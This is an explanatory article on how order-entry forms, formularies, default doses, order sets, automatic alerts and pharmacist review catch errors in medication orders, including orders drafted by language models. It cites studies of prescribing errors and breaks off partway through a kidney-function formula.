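# Order-entry systems, formularies, alerts and pharmacist review as safety checks on AI-generated medication orders

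## What is a medication order, and what checks does it pass?

A medication order is a prescriber's instruction that a particular patient should receive a particular drug in a particular way. In hospitals and clinics, the order passes through an electronic form, a list of approved drugs, automatic warnings and a pharmacist's review before the patient gets the drug, and any of these can change or stop it. Hospitals built these checks around human prescribers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also draft medication orders, and they place orders in simulated patient records. How safe this is depends partly on the model and partly on which checks its orders go through.

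### The parts of an order

A simple medication order might read "amoxicillin, 500 milligrams, by mouth, every eight hours, for five days, for pneumonia." It specifies the drug, dose, unit, route, frequency, duration and indication, which is the reason for the treatment. Each part can be wrong on its own. For example, writing milligrams instead of micrograms multiplies the dose by a thousand, while the rest of the order still looks normal.

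*Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015) sets out the minimum contents of a medication order in US hospitals. This guidance from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) on its hospital rules requires every order to include the patient's name, the date and time, the drug, its dose, frequency and route, and the prescriber's name. Where they apply, the order must also include the patient's age and weight, any dose calculation, the exact strength or concentration, the quantity or duration, and instructions for use. A later revision, *A-0405* (2020), keeps the same list. The guidance also requires each hospital to settle on one approach to recording weight, because if prescribers may use either pounds or kilograms, some doses will need a conversion and others will not.

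The indication is not on the list. CMS mentions that some writers want staff to confirm an "appropriate reason" before giving a drug, but sees no consensus for adding it to the standard checks. Without a recorded indication, software cannot check whether a drug suits its purpose.

The same order can be written as free text or as a structured order. Free text is ordinary prose, like the amoxicillin line above. A structured order has separate coded fields for drug, dose, unit, route, frequency and duration. A pharmacist can read both, but software can reliably check only the structured order against a dose limit or a list of allergies.

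### From decision to dose

After choosing a treatment, the prescriber opens the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patient data, and enters the order through computerized provider order entry (CPOE, or just order entry). Order entry sends the order directly to the people who will carry it out. Most hospitals and outpatient practices now have some form of it, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. Paper orders first had to be transcribed by a clerk, pharmacist or technician, who had to decipher the handwriting. PSNet cites a classic study of hospital inpatients in which about 90% of medication errors arose at ordering or transcription. Order entry eliminates the handwriting, but prescribers can still make mistakes when deciding what to order.

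Once the prescriber signs the order, it goes to the pharmacy for pharmacist verification. Before the pharmacy dispenses anything, a pharmacist checks the order for allergies and interactions with the patient's other drugs, among other things. On the ward, a nurse then confirms the "five rights" (patient, medication, dose, route and time) and gives the drug. Outside hospital, the patient or a family member usually takes the nurse's place. CMS counts monitoring the patient afterwards as a separate stage.

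The nurse checks for an unsafe dose and a documented allergy, but mostly compares the drug in hand with the order. A nurse can follow an incorrect order exactly and harm the patient, as CMS warns. Most of the checking for bad orders therefore has to happen before the pharmacy releases the drug.

Some of the earlier checks narrow what a prescriber can order in the first place:

- Structured fields accept only certain kinds of entry, and often only choices from a menu.
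- A pre-filled dose is the dose, route and frequency that the form offers by default once the prescriber has picked a drug.
- An order set is a prepared group of orders for one condition or procedure, which the institution has approved in advance.
- A formulary is the list of drugs that an institution, insurer or programme allows, with its restrictions and substitutions.

Other checks examine an order after it has been written. Decision support software compares the order with patient data and drug knowledge, and warns the prescriber with an alert. A prescriber who goes ahead despite an alert is said to override it. A hard stop is an alert that the prescriber cannot dismiss without changing the order or getting permission. The pharmacist also checks the order, and has the advantage of being able to read the notes and phone the prescriber.

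Some software checks restrict prescribers much more than others. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) graded the checks at an Australian children's hospital on an existing five-level scale. At the strictest level, the prescriber cannot proceed, either because the menu omits an option, such as a route unsuitable for that drug, or because a hard stop blocks the signature until someone has calculated a weight-based dose. The second level is alerts that require a reason for the override, and the third is alerts that only inform, such as a notice that only intensive care may use 3% sodium chloride. The fourth is guidance, such as pre-filled entries and red lettering for easily confused drugs, and the fifth is no support.

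The scale groups a missing menu option with a hard stop because both prevent the order, but they work differently. A missing option protects even if the prescriber never notices it, but only against mistakes that the menu's designers foresaw. A hard stop interrupts a prescriber who has already made a choice, and its value depends on accurate patient data. Neither check applies to free text written outside the order form.

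### Errors and harm

Under the usual US definition, a medication error is any avoidable event that could harm a patient or lead to "inappropriate medication use" while a professional, patient or consumer has control of the drug. This definition, which does not require actual harm, comes from *About Medication Errors*, a page by the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). An adverse drug event is harm to a patient from a drug, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

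PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) illustrates the terms with heparin, an intravenous drug for blood clots, dosed by body weight. A prescriber who orders the wrong dose has made a medication error even if the pharmacist catches it. If the patient receives the wrong dose but isn't harmed, the result is a potential adverse drug event. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) also uses that term for intercepted errors. If the overdose causes bleeding, the result is an actual, preventable adverse drug event. PSNet calls an event ameliorable if staff could have reduced the harm by responding properly to abnormal blood tests. Some patients are also harmed by drugs that staff prescribed and gave correctly. By the usual estimate, about half of all adverse drug events are preventable.

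For severity, many hospitals and researchers use a scale from the same council. The NCC MERP (2022) version runs from A to I:

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | No error |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | Reached the patient; staff had to monitor to confirm there was no harm, or step in to prevent it | Error, no harm |
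| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or lengthened one | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | Intervention needed to keep the patient alive | Error, harm |
| I | Death | Error, death |

Categories E, F, G and I require only that the error may have contributed to the outcome. An omission, such as failing to order a needed drug, counts as reaching the patient.

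The letter records the outcome of an error, which doesn't depend only on the size of the mistake. The same tenfold overdose is rated B if a pharmacist stops it and I if the patient dies. Orders that an AI system places in a simulated record never reach a real patient, so researchers grading them can only estimate what harm might have followed.

*The impact of transition to a digital hospital on medication errors* (Engstrom, McCourt and colleagues, 2023) measured prescribing errors on a geriatric and a rehabilitation ward in Queensland as they moved from a paper-based hospital to a fully digital one. A research pharmacist audited the orders, and an expert panel ruled on each suspected error. The share of orders with at least one error was 52.8% of 5,072 in the paper hospital and 15.7% of 3,699 in the digital one, but the share with an error that could have caused death or lasting harm was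 2.6% in both. The panel found one preventable adverse drug event in the paper period and none in the digital one, on wards whose patients were medically stable.

These percentages depend heavily on what the auditors count. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, included inappropriate abbreviations. "Overdose" errors rose from 2.3% to 11.9% after the move, but all of them were as-needed orders with no maximum daily dose. That omission could be dangerous with an opioid but hardly matters with many other drugs, particularly as the software alerted nurses who tried to give the next dose too early. The protocol *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* cites earlier reviews of paper prescribing that found median error rates of 7% to 32% of orders, well below the Queensland figure for paper.

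The denominator matters as much. In *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) pooled 61 studies of children in hospital and found errors in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administered doses, while 54% of the children experienced at least one error. They warn against comparing these numbers, since one child may receive dozens of doses. Even among studies that counted prescriptions, results ranged from 1.5% to 65.6%.

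### Valid orders and appropriate orders

An order is valid when the order form accepts it, which means the required fields are filled in and the system allows each entry. It is appropriate when it is right for the patient, given their diagnosis, allergies, kidney function, other drugs and plan of care. An order can meet either standard without meeting the other.

The amoxicillin order is valid for almost any adult but dangerous for someone with a severe penicillin allergy. If the allergy is in the patient's coded allergy list, an alert should appear. If a nurse recorded it only in a note, the software may have nothing to compare the order against, and the order goes through without a warning.

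Alerts can also flag correct orders. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a rare kidney disorder whose doctors prescribed potassium. The system raised a high-severity alert because the order exceeded both the maximum daily dose and the usual frequency. The order was correct because the child, who was under a specialist's care, was constantly losing potassium in the urine. The same article cautions against treating the absence of an alert as proof that an order is safe, since the software only applies the rules it has to the data it has.

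Some evidence suggests that digital ordering improves validity more than appropriateness. On the Queensland wards, Engstrom and colleagues found that procedural errors, such as illegible entries or a missing route, fell from 32.1% of orders to 1.3%. Dosing errors fell by more than half. Therapeutic errors, which include drug interactions, duplicate treatments and drugs that had already caused the patient a reaction, went from 0.6% to 0.7%, although the new system had alerts for several of them. Those two rates are based on only 32 and 28 orders, and an earlier Australian study did find a reduction, so the result doesn't show that software can't reduce therapeutic errors. But it is much easier for a form to require an entry than to ensure that the entry is sensible. Engstrom and colleagues considered a hard stop that would force prescribers to enter a maximum dose, but worried that some would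 just type a dash.

AI output can fail in the same way. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2023, all since superseded, to write drug regimens for intensive-care cases. For a patient with raised pressure in the skull, one model recommended 250 mL of 23.4% saline, when the typical dose is 30 mL. Each part of the recommendation looks plausible by itself, because 23.4% saline is used in this emergency and 250 mL is an ordinary volume for a weaker solution. An order form without a volume limit for that concentration would accept it. A form pre-filled with 30 mL would at least require someone to change the number.

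### Three ways AI output can enter

In the saline case, the model produced prose, which a clinician has to read, agree with and enter by hand before it becomes an order. The order form and alerts then check what the clinician types, not the model's own text. This retyping is a kind of transcription, which order entry was supposed to remove, and the clinician may correct the model's text or miscopy it.

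A model can also fill in the fields and leave a structured draft for a clinician to sign, as some commercial products now do. This avoids the retyping, and the software can check the draft before anyone signs it. The clinician then reviews the order instead of composing it, and a completed form is evidence only that the draft is valid.

Finally, an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools) can read the record and submit the order without a clinician in between. Any alert then goes to the agent, if the designers have set it up to receive alerts, and the pharmacist may be the first person to look at the order. Researchers have tried this in simulated records. In US hospitals, CMS guidance still requires that every drug staff give be ordered by a practitioner or covered by a standing order that a practitioner authenticates afterwards.

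## What do structured fields, pre-filled doses, order sets and formularies prevent?

An order form narrows a prescriber's choices before anyone signs the order. The software offers a list of drugs, then the strengths and routes available for the chosen drug, and it often fills in a usual dose. This prevents many errors without anyone having to notice them, but the form can also cause errors.

### Structured fields

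The first field names the drug, and every system that handles the order must link that name to the same drug. A prescriber may know the drug by one brand name, the pharmacy may stock another brand, and the patient's allergy list may contain only the ingredient. Drug dictionaries therefore give each product a standard name and a code. RxNorm, which the US National Library of Medicine produces, is a designated standard for exchanging clinical information between US federal systems. Its name for a generic drug gives the ingredient, strength and dose form, as in "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet", and a branded version adds the brand in brackets. RxNorm also links each product to its active ingredients, so software can match a naproxen allergy to an order for a brand that contains naproxen, even if the prescriber doesn't know that brand.

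The dictionary gives no standard name to about 40% of the names in its source vocabularies, according to the National Library of Medicine, because they are too ambiguous or fall outside its scope, as foods and medical devices do. Prescribers and pharmacies may also use drug files that don't match. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a study of pharmacists in Nebraska, one pharmacist described prescriptions whose product code differed from the pharmacy's own, so staff had to "retype drug by memory".

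Once the prescriber picks a product, the form can restrict the remaining fields. For a naproxen tablet, it can offer "by mouth" and leave out "intravenous". Units come from a fixed list, so nobody has to work out whether a handwritten order means milligrams or micrograms. If a required field is empty, the prescriber can't sign. These rules prevent illegible, incomplete or physically impossible orders.

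*Risk factors for medication errors in the electronic and manual prescription* compared about 2,000 electronic prescriptions with about 2,000 handwritten ones in Brasília. All of the electronic prescriptions were legible, compared with 69.5% of the handwritten ones. The date was missing from 42 handwritten prescriptions and 4 electronic ones, and a registration number was missing from 25.3% of the handwritten prescriptions and 10.8% of the electronic ones. But an electronic system doesn't make prescribers complete a field that they can leave blank. The bed number was missing from 95.3% of the electronic prescriptions and 86.1% of the handwritten ones.

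The Nebraska pharmacists' experience was also mixed. They gave 234 reports of kinds of error that electronic prescribing had reduced, 170 of them about legibility, and 237 reports of errors seen since its introduction, most often wrong information. One system displayed 1½ as 1 because it did not recognise fractions. These counts show that the kinds of error changed, but they can't show whether errors rose or fell overall because they are based on pharmacists' impressions.

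For children, and for some drugs in adults, the form also has to calculate the dose. A common dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a child is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The prescriber selects that rate, and the software multiplies it by the recorded weight, which gives 300 mg for a 20 kg child. The software can then compare this with a maximum dose and round it to an amount that staff can measure. If the liquid contains 160 mg in 5 mL, for example, 300 mg is 9.375 mL, which staff can't measure exactly. Rounding rules have also caused dose errors, according to incident reports that Raban and colleagues cite in their study of an Australian children's hospital.

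A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but it can't detect a wrong weight. If someone records the same child's 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, the software will correctly calculate 660 mg, more than twice the intended dose. An old weight is harder to spot. Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, traced one wrong dose to an out-of-date weight that staff had copied accurately from emergency department notes.

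Structured fields restrict AI systems as much as people. A language model that writes prose can recommend a strength that no manufacturer makes. If it has to choose from closed lists, as the ordering agent MIRA does, it can't submit that strength, though it can still choose the wrong drug.

### Pre-filled doses

Most defaults start as an "order sentence", a template that hospital staff write in advance with the most common dose, route and frequency for a drug, often for one indication. At the Australian children's hospital, the software filtered these templates by the patient's age and weight, so a prescriber treating a toddler would not see adult doses.

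In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, typing the name of an opioid filled the form with an order for 12 tablets, one to be taken four times a day for three days. The prescriber could type over this without giving a reason. Many people leave such an entry alone because changing it takes effort, or because they assume the institution recommends it. A prescriber who doesn't remember the usual dose also has nothing better to enter.

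Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomised 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments of a health system in the Bronx. Half of the sites kept their existing forms, where the default was typically 30 tablets or blank. The others got a default of 10 tablets for new prescriptions of common short-acting opioids. The trial included 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

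With the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the control sites, where the forms had not changed, from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Bachhuber and colleagues attributed 7.6 percentage points to the default, about half of the rise. A simple before-and-after study would have attributed the whole rise to it. The average prescription shrank by 2.1 tablets. Even with the new default, almost half of the prescriptions were for more than 10 tablets, so a default is much weaker than a limit.

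Patients at the sites with the new default did not have significantly more repeat prescriptions, clinic visits, emergency visits or hospital stays in the next 30 days. But in an exploratory analysis, the change raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points among patients who received the more tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, relative to patients on other opioids. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients taking the more tightly controlled opioids.

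Other research mostly agrees that defaults change prescribing. In the review *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, six of eight studies of default quantities reported a reduction in the amount of opioid prescribed. Bachhuber and colleagues note that two studies that removed defaults, so that prescribers had to choose a quantity themselves, had mixed results. All of this research concerns how much of a drug the patient takes home. A pre-filled dose probably influences prescribers in the same way, but these trials did not measure whether it prevents wrong doses.

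A default that is wrong for the patient can do harm if no one changes it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, analysed 324 reports involving default values. Of these, 200 concerned wrong times, 71 wrong doses and 28 automatic stop functions, which end an order after a set period unless someone renews it. Where the source of the wrong entry was known, it was usually a default that someone had failed to change. In other cases the software had overwritten what the user typed or filled in a field the user left blank.

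Of the 324 reports, 314 described errors without harm and six described unsafe conditions. The other four patients suffered temporary harm:

- One received too much muscle relaxant because the prescriber accepted a default dose that was higher than intended.
- One received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose.
- One developed a fever after a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic.
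- One had rising sodium levels because a default note assigned an antidiuretic drug to respiratory therapy. The nurses assumed that the respiratory therapists were giving it, and nobody was.

These reports show how defaults cause errors but not how often, because nobody counted the orders in which a default was harmless or prevented an error.

Prescribers can also introduce errors by changing only part of a default. Raban and colleagues give the example of a prescriber who selects an intravenous template for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron and changes the route to oral, but leaves the comment "infuse over 15 minutes". A prescriber who changes a template has to look for everything else that depended on the old value.

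An AI-written draft resembles a default, but hospital staff can check a default once and use it for thousands of patients. A model writes each draft afresh, so whoever signs it may be the first person to see an error in it.

### Order sets

An order set extends defaults from a single drug to a whole episode of care. A set for the day after a knee replacement might include pain relief, a drug to prevent blood clots, fluids, blood tests and physiotherapy, with some already ticked and others left for the surgeon to tick. Typically, clinicians in the specialty draft the set, pharmacists check its drugs and doses, and a hospital committee approves it before technical staff build it into the EHR.

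Order sets mainly add protection against omissions. PSNet gives the example of a clinician who fails to order clot prevention after a joint replacement. Structured fields can't help here because they apply only once someone has started an order, whereas an order set shows the clinician the missing drug. Order sets also reduce variation because colleagues treating similar patients start from the same list, but this means they also start with any mistakes in it.

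Pre-ticked boxes are a particular risk. An expert interviewed in Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* warned of putting processes "on autopilot" and ordering things the clinician doesn't want. Raban and colleagues describe a 2006 US study of 6,916 orders for children in hospital, in which using order sets was the second most frequent cause of technology-related errors, after wrong choices from menus.

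Order sets also go out of date as new drugs appear, old drugs gain new uses and guidelines change. Somebody has to notice each change and find every set it affects. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee maintains 1,496 order sets, according to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*. They point out that an expert may well spot a wrong item in a long list but has much more trouble noticing a missing one.

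Liu and colleagues tried to automate part of this review with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They gave copies of it five different roles:

- a critic that examined the order set for missing, outdated or inappropriate items
- a searcher that looked for relevant articles and guidelines
- a retriever that found passages in a library of about 52 million words, including medical handbooks and journal summaries
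- a checker that looked up drug classes and whether drugs were still on the market
- a summariser that turned the results into a list of suggestions.

Liu and colleagues first tested the system on 45 order sets, removing one correct drug from each and adding one unrelated drug. The system restored 41 of the missing drugs and flagged 38 of the unrelated ones. These figures probably overstate its performance, because the researchers used the same 45 sets to refine its instructions.

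The system did less well on real, unaltered sets. Three physicians rated 96 suggestions for nine heavily used sets and found 54% highly accurate, but only 19% highly useful and 16% highly feasible. One physician then reviewed 639 suggestions for another 62 sets and found 122 (19%) useful. The system made at least one useful suggestion for 52 of the 62 sets. One suggestion was to add the anticoagulant apixaban to the orders after a knee replacement, and the team requested that change. Another was to check why a dialysis set listed sodium bicarbonate for blood pressure support, which is not the drug's usual purpose.

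The physicians identified no invented facts among the 96 suggestions, although they often disagreed about ratings. Processing an order set cost between 29 and 58 cents, but having physicians read the suggestions would cost more. At about ten suggestions per set, Vanderbilt's whole collection would produce some 15,000, and a physician would reject four in five. A filter trained on the physicians' ratings removed 29% of the suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones. Skipping human review would be risky because a mistake in an order set can affect every patient whose clinician uses it.

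### Formularies

A formulary determines which drugs the form offers. In a hospital, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee maintains it. Its members are mainly physicians and pharmacists, usually with nurses and administrators. When a clinician asks for a new drug, the committee compares its benefits, risks and cost with those of drugs already on the list. It can accept the drug, reject it or accept it with restrictions.

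A restriction may limit a drug to certain specialists, wards or indications. Many hospitals require an infectious disease specialist to approve some powerful antibiotics, to slow the spread of resistance. How well a restriction works depends on how the software applies it. The software can leave the drug off the menu for everyone else, hold the order until a specialist approves it, or just display a notice, as the Australian children's hospital did for 3% saline. With only a notice, a prescriber on the wrong ward could still place the order.

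Formularies also let pharmacists substitute one product for another. In generic substitution, the pharmacist supplies a different manufacturer's version of the same drug. In therapeutic interchange, the pharmacist supplies a different drug with a similar effect, under rules that the committee has approved in advance. If a patient takes omeprazole for acid reflux and the hospital stocks only pantoprazole, the pharmacist can switch them without phoning the prescriber. The rules have to specify doses as well as drugs, since 10 mg of rosuvastatin lowers cholesterol roughly as much as 20 mg of atorvastatin. Someone also has to reverse the switch when the patient leaves the hospital, or the patient may take both drugs at home.

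A shorter list should reduce errors because it contains fewer drugs with similar names and fewer strengths to confuse, and because staff get to know the remaining drugs better. If the pharmacy stocks a single concentration of a dangerous infusion, nobody can pick up the wrong one. In earlier work at two adult hospitals with different order-entry systems, Raban and colleagues found fewer wrong selections where the menus had fewer options. Two systems can differ in many other ways, so this supports the idea that shorter lists reduce errors but doesn't prove it.

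Some patients need a drug that isn't on the formulary. They may have an allergy to the standard choice, a rare disease, or a condition that has responded to only one drug. Hospitals usually have a procedure for requesting such drugs, but it takes time, and a hurried clinician may settle for a less suitable drug that is on the formulary. Outside hospital, the formulary usually belongs to an insurer and determines what the insurer will pay for. The prescriber can still order another drug, but the patient may not be able to afford it.

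A language model giving advice in prose has no access to a hospital's formulary unless someone supplies it. It may recommend a sensible drug that the pharmacy doesn't have, which leaves a clinician or pharmacist to find a replacement. A restricted list can also limit the AI system itself, as in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.

### Wrong lines, wrong charts and wrong units

Structured ordering replaces some writing errors with selection errors. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 prescribers described people picking the wrong item from a drop-down list. The item above or below the intended drug may treat an entirely different condition. Some systems also suggest a drug after the first few letters, and prescribers can easily accept the wrong suggestion. One junior doctor said that with written prescribing, "you know what you're writing".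 A prescriber has to think of a drug's name to write it, but not to click on it.

Prescribers can also order the right drug in the wrong patient's chart. According to Raban and colleagues, this can happen when a prescriber mistypes a record number, chooses the wrong name from a list, returns to a record opened earlier, or uses a terminal where a colleague has left another patient's record open. They consider such errors more likely with order entry than with paper charts. Prescribers in the interview study partly blamed being able to order remotely, without seeing the patient. Structured fields do little to prevent these errors because the order may be valid for the patient whose chart is open.

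Dose fields create a third opportunity for error when some are in milligrams and others are in milligrams per kilogram. The 20 kg child needs 300 mg of acetaminophen, which is 15 mg/kg. A prescriber who types 15 into a field for total milligrams orders one-twentieth of the intended dose, and one who types 300 into a per-kilogram field orders 6,000 mg. A maximum-dose limit would stop the overdose but not the underdose.

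System-related errors can cancel out much of the benefit of electronic prescribing. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (2012) compared hospital wards before and after they introduced electronic prescribing. Afterwards, system-related errors made up 34.8% of all prescribing errors. Clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission, but would have fallen to 0.83 without the system-related ones. Only 3% of the system-related errors were serious.

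The children's hospital data are more worrying. Raban and colleagues took 1,315 prescribing errors with at least moderate potential for harm, from a review of 35,322 orders, and had pharmacists judge whether the design or workings of the order-entry system had contributed. The share rose steeply with severity:

| Potential harm | Errors | Technology-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1,130 | 309 | 27% |
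| Major | 164 | 102 | 62% |
| Serious (could cause death) | 21 | 17 | 81% |

There were few serious errors, but the trend is clear across the three groups. This may be because a prescriber's knowledge limits what they will deliberately order, while a slip on the screen can produce a dose that no prescriber would consider.

Technology-related errors persisted as users gained experience with the system. They fell from 1.47 per 100 orders just after the launch to 0.87 a year later, but rose to 1.11 after four years, which was not significantly different from the initial rate. The most common cause throughout was the new workflow. For example, a prescriber might fail to refresh the list of current drugs and miss a recent change. Duplicate treatment was the most common result. When the researchers re-entered the faulty orders five years after the launch, the software offered some protection against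 only 32.7% of the errors.

Prescribers abandon many orders before signing them. *Abandoned Inpatient Orders* (2026) tracked 6.8 million medication orders at two large US health systems using silent alerts, which record an event without showing the prescriber anything. Prescribers left 11.2% of orders unsigned for 24 hours at one system and 25.0% at the other. They placed more than half of the abandoned orders again within a day, which suggests that many had been interrupted rather than caught as errors.

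An AI agent that submits coded orders through a data connection can't click the wrong item, but it still has to match the patient to the right record and choose among drug entries that may differ by a single word, such as "extended-release".

### When free text contradicts the fields

No form can anticipate every instruction. *Effect of EHR User Interface Changes on Internal Prescription Discrepancies* (Turchin, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of telling a patient to take a drug at least two hours apart from anything containing iron. Doses that change over time are also awkward to enter. In intensive care, where staff adjust infusions as the patient's condition changes, clinicians often add permitted dose ranges as free-text orders, according to *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support*.

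*Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* explains that the US standard for electronic prescriptions at the time allowed coded patient directions, but most prescriptions still put the directions in a 140-character free-text field. Prescribers can write "take one capsule once every day" in many ways, and some are unclear enough that the pharmacist has to call.

The most dangerous case is a prescription whose coded fields and note disagree. For example, the dose might be one capsule three times a day in the coded fields but two tablets three times a day in the note's instructions to the patient. Both instructions are legible and complete, and often nobody can tell from the prescription which one the prescriber meant.

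Turchin and colleagues measured how often this happens at Partners HealthCare, a hospital and clinic network in Massachusetts. They randomly selected 10,000 prescriptions with free-text instructions from every month between 2004 and 2011, leaving out common harmless notes such as "take with food". A language-processing program compared the text with the coded fields and found contradictions in 175,725 of about 954,000 prescriptions, or 18.4%. The program missed some contradictions and reported others that did not exist, but two pharmacy students who checked 1,000 prescriptions by hand found a similar rate, 20.1%.

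Turchin and colleagues identified two main causes. Some prescribers accept the defaults in the coded fields and type the real prescription in the note, often because the dose changes during treatment. The system had a structured way to enter such regimens, but prescribers seldom used it, probably because it was slow. In other cases, the coded fields and the note agree at first, but someone later updates only one of them.

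Other studies have found much lower rates when they counted all prescriptions. HealthDay's *Computerized Prescription Order Errors a Risk for Patients* (2009) describes a study by Hardeep Singh and colleagues in which 33 pharmacists reported such inconsistencies in 532 of 55,992 prescriptions, just under 1%. The two results are compatible because Turchin and colleagues looked only at prescriptions with substantial free text, while Singh's team included those without any and relied on pharmacists to notice and report problems. The 18.4% figure is more relevant for judging what happens when someone adds free text to a coded order.

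The problem also extends beyond one network. An analysis of 26,341 notes, sent to US community pharmacies from 492 prescribing systems in one week of 2013, found 3,841 instances of directions that conflicted with the proper directions field, about one for every seven notes. Of all the notes, 71% were unnecessary or contained information that belonged in its own field. Surescripts (2021), which runs a large US network for electronic prescriptions, reviewed 5,000 more recent notes in *Evaluating the Appropriateness of Free Text Notes in Electronic Prescriptions* and found nearly the same share, 72%. It had expected a newer version of the prescribing standard to help. Prescribers using the new version wrote fewer notes, so problem notes fell from 11.6% to 9.4% of all prescriptions, but the notes they wrote were no better.

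Free text also causes problems between prescribing and dispensing. Cochran, Klepser and Morien (2014), in *From physician intent to the pharmacy label*, followed prescriptions from the physician's note to the dispensed drug and found a small but significant rate of discrepancies at each stage, often where the prescriber had entered free-text instructions. Some prescribers also cancel an old prescription in the free text of a new one. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* warns that pharmacies may miss these instructions and dispense a drug the patient should have stopped. That study did not trace what happened to patients. Turchin and colleagues also described only the harm that contradictions might cause, which ranges from none to severe.

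Changes to the screen have helped a little. Turchin and colleagues found that adding "as directed" to the frequency menu reduced contradictions by 195 per monthly sample of 10,000, and that a warning shown when the prescriber clicked on the notes field reduced them by 145, for a combined drop of about three percentage points. But "as directed" removes the contradiction by removing the coded frequency, which the software needs to calculate the total daily dose. Dhavle, Corley and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of a user guidance reminder*, tested a faint reminder inside the notes field. Fifteen months later, prescribers were using the field 18.7% less than before.

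Another approach is to let prescribers write prose and convert it afterwards. Waikar (2025), in *An AI "Copilot" Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk*, describes MEDIC, a language model that researchers from Stanford and Amazon developed to turn prescribers' directions into standard instructions for patients. The general-purpose models they tried first made more errors than the pharmacy's existing rule-based software, so they trained a model on 1,000 directions annotated by experts and added safeguards from pharmacy guidelines. A rival model trained on 1.5 million prescriptions matched the pharmacists' wording more closely, but MEDIC did much better when pharmacists checked for clinical errors. A small difference in wording can be a serious error, since changing "weekly" to "daily" multiplies the total dose by seven. In Amazon Pharmacy's own system, MEDIC reduced near-misses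 (errors that staff caught before the patient received the instructions) by about a third.

MEDIC starts from the directions the prescriber wrote, so it can't correct a bad decision. An AI system that fills in coded fields and adds a note can write a note that contradicts the fields, just as a prescriber can. If the fields still contain a default dose and the intended dose is in the note, dose-checking software will check the default.

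## How well do automatic alerts catch dangerous orders?

US hospitals can test their automatic alerts by entering a standard set of unsafe orders for imaginary patients and counting how many the system flags. In 2009 the average hospital's system flagged about half, and more recent averages are between two-thirds and three-quarters. Alerts also have to change what prescribers do, but in most studies prescribers override more than half of them.

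### How software produces an alert

A doctor might order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the patient's usual warfarin dose can start to cause bleeding.

The check usually starts when the doctor selects the drug or signs the order. The software takes the codes of the new drug and the patient's current drugs and looks up each pair in a medication knowledge base, a database of drug risks and rules that most hospitals buy from a specialist company. The entry for warfarin and this antibiotic contains grades for the severity of the interaction and the strength of the evidence, along with a recommended response, such as extra blood tests.

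Whether the doctor sees a warning then depends on the hospital's settings. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the options in Medi-Span, a knowledge base from Wolters Kluwer. A hospital can set a minimum severity and a minimum level of evidence for interaction alerts, and how far an order must exceed the recommended dose to trigger a dose alert. It can turn off duplicate-therapy warnings for whole classes of drugs, and it can limit allergy warnings to the exact drug or extend them to related ones. Some hospitals also change the severity rating of individual interactions, for example from severe to moderate.

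Alerts in lower severity tiers usually appear as a passive notice, such as a coloured flag, while those in higher tiers open a window that interrupts the order. Hospitals generally reserve hard stops for a few very dangerous orders.

### What each check misses

Five checks do most of the work, and each depends on different parts of the record.

| Check | What the software compares | What can defeat it |
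|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The new drug with each current drug | A drug missing from the list, such as one bought without a prescription |
| Allergy | The drug's ingredients and class with the coded allergy list | An allergy that staff recorded only in a note |
| Dose range | The single dose and daily total with limits, sometimes by age or weight | A missing weight, or a frequency of "as directed" |
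| Kidney function | The drug and dose with recent blood tests | No recent test, or kidneys that have worsened since |
| Duplicate therapy | The drug's ingredient or class with current orders | An order in another system, or a drug without a code |

The dose check has to account for frequency as well as amount. A 600 mg dose of ibuprofen is ordinary, but taken every three hours it adds up to 4,800 mg a day, above the usual prescription maximum of 3,200 mg. Software that compares only single doses with a limit would accept the order.

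For the kidney check, the software may first have to estimate how well the kidneys work. A common formula gives the rate at which they clear creatinine, a waste product, in millilitres per minute:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

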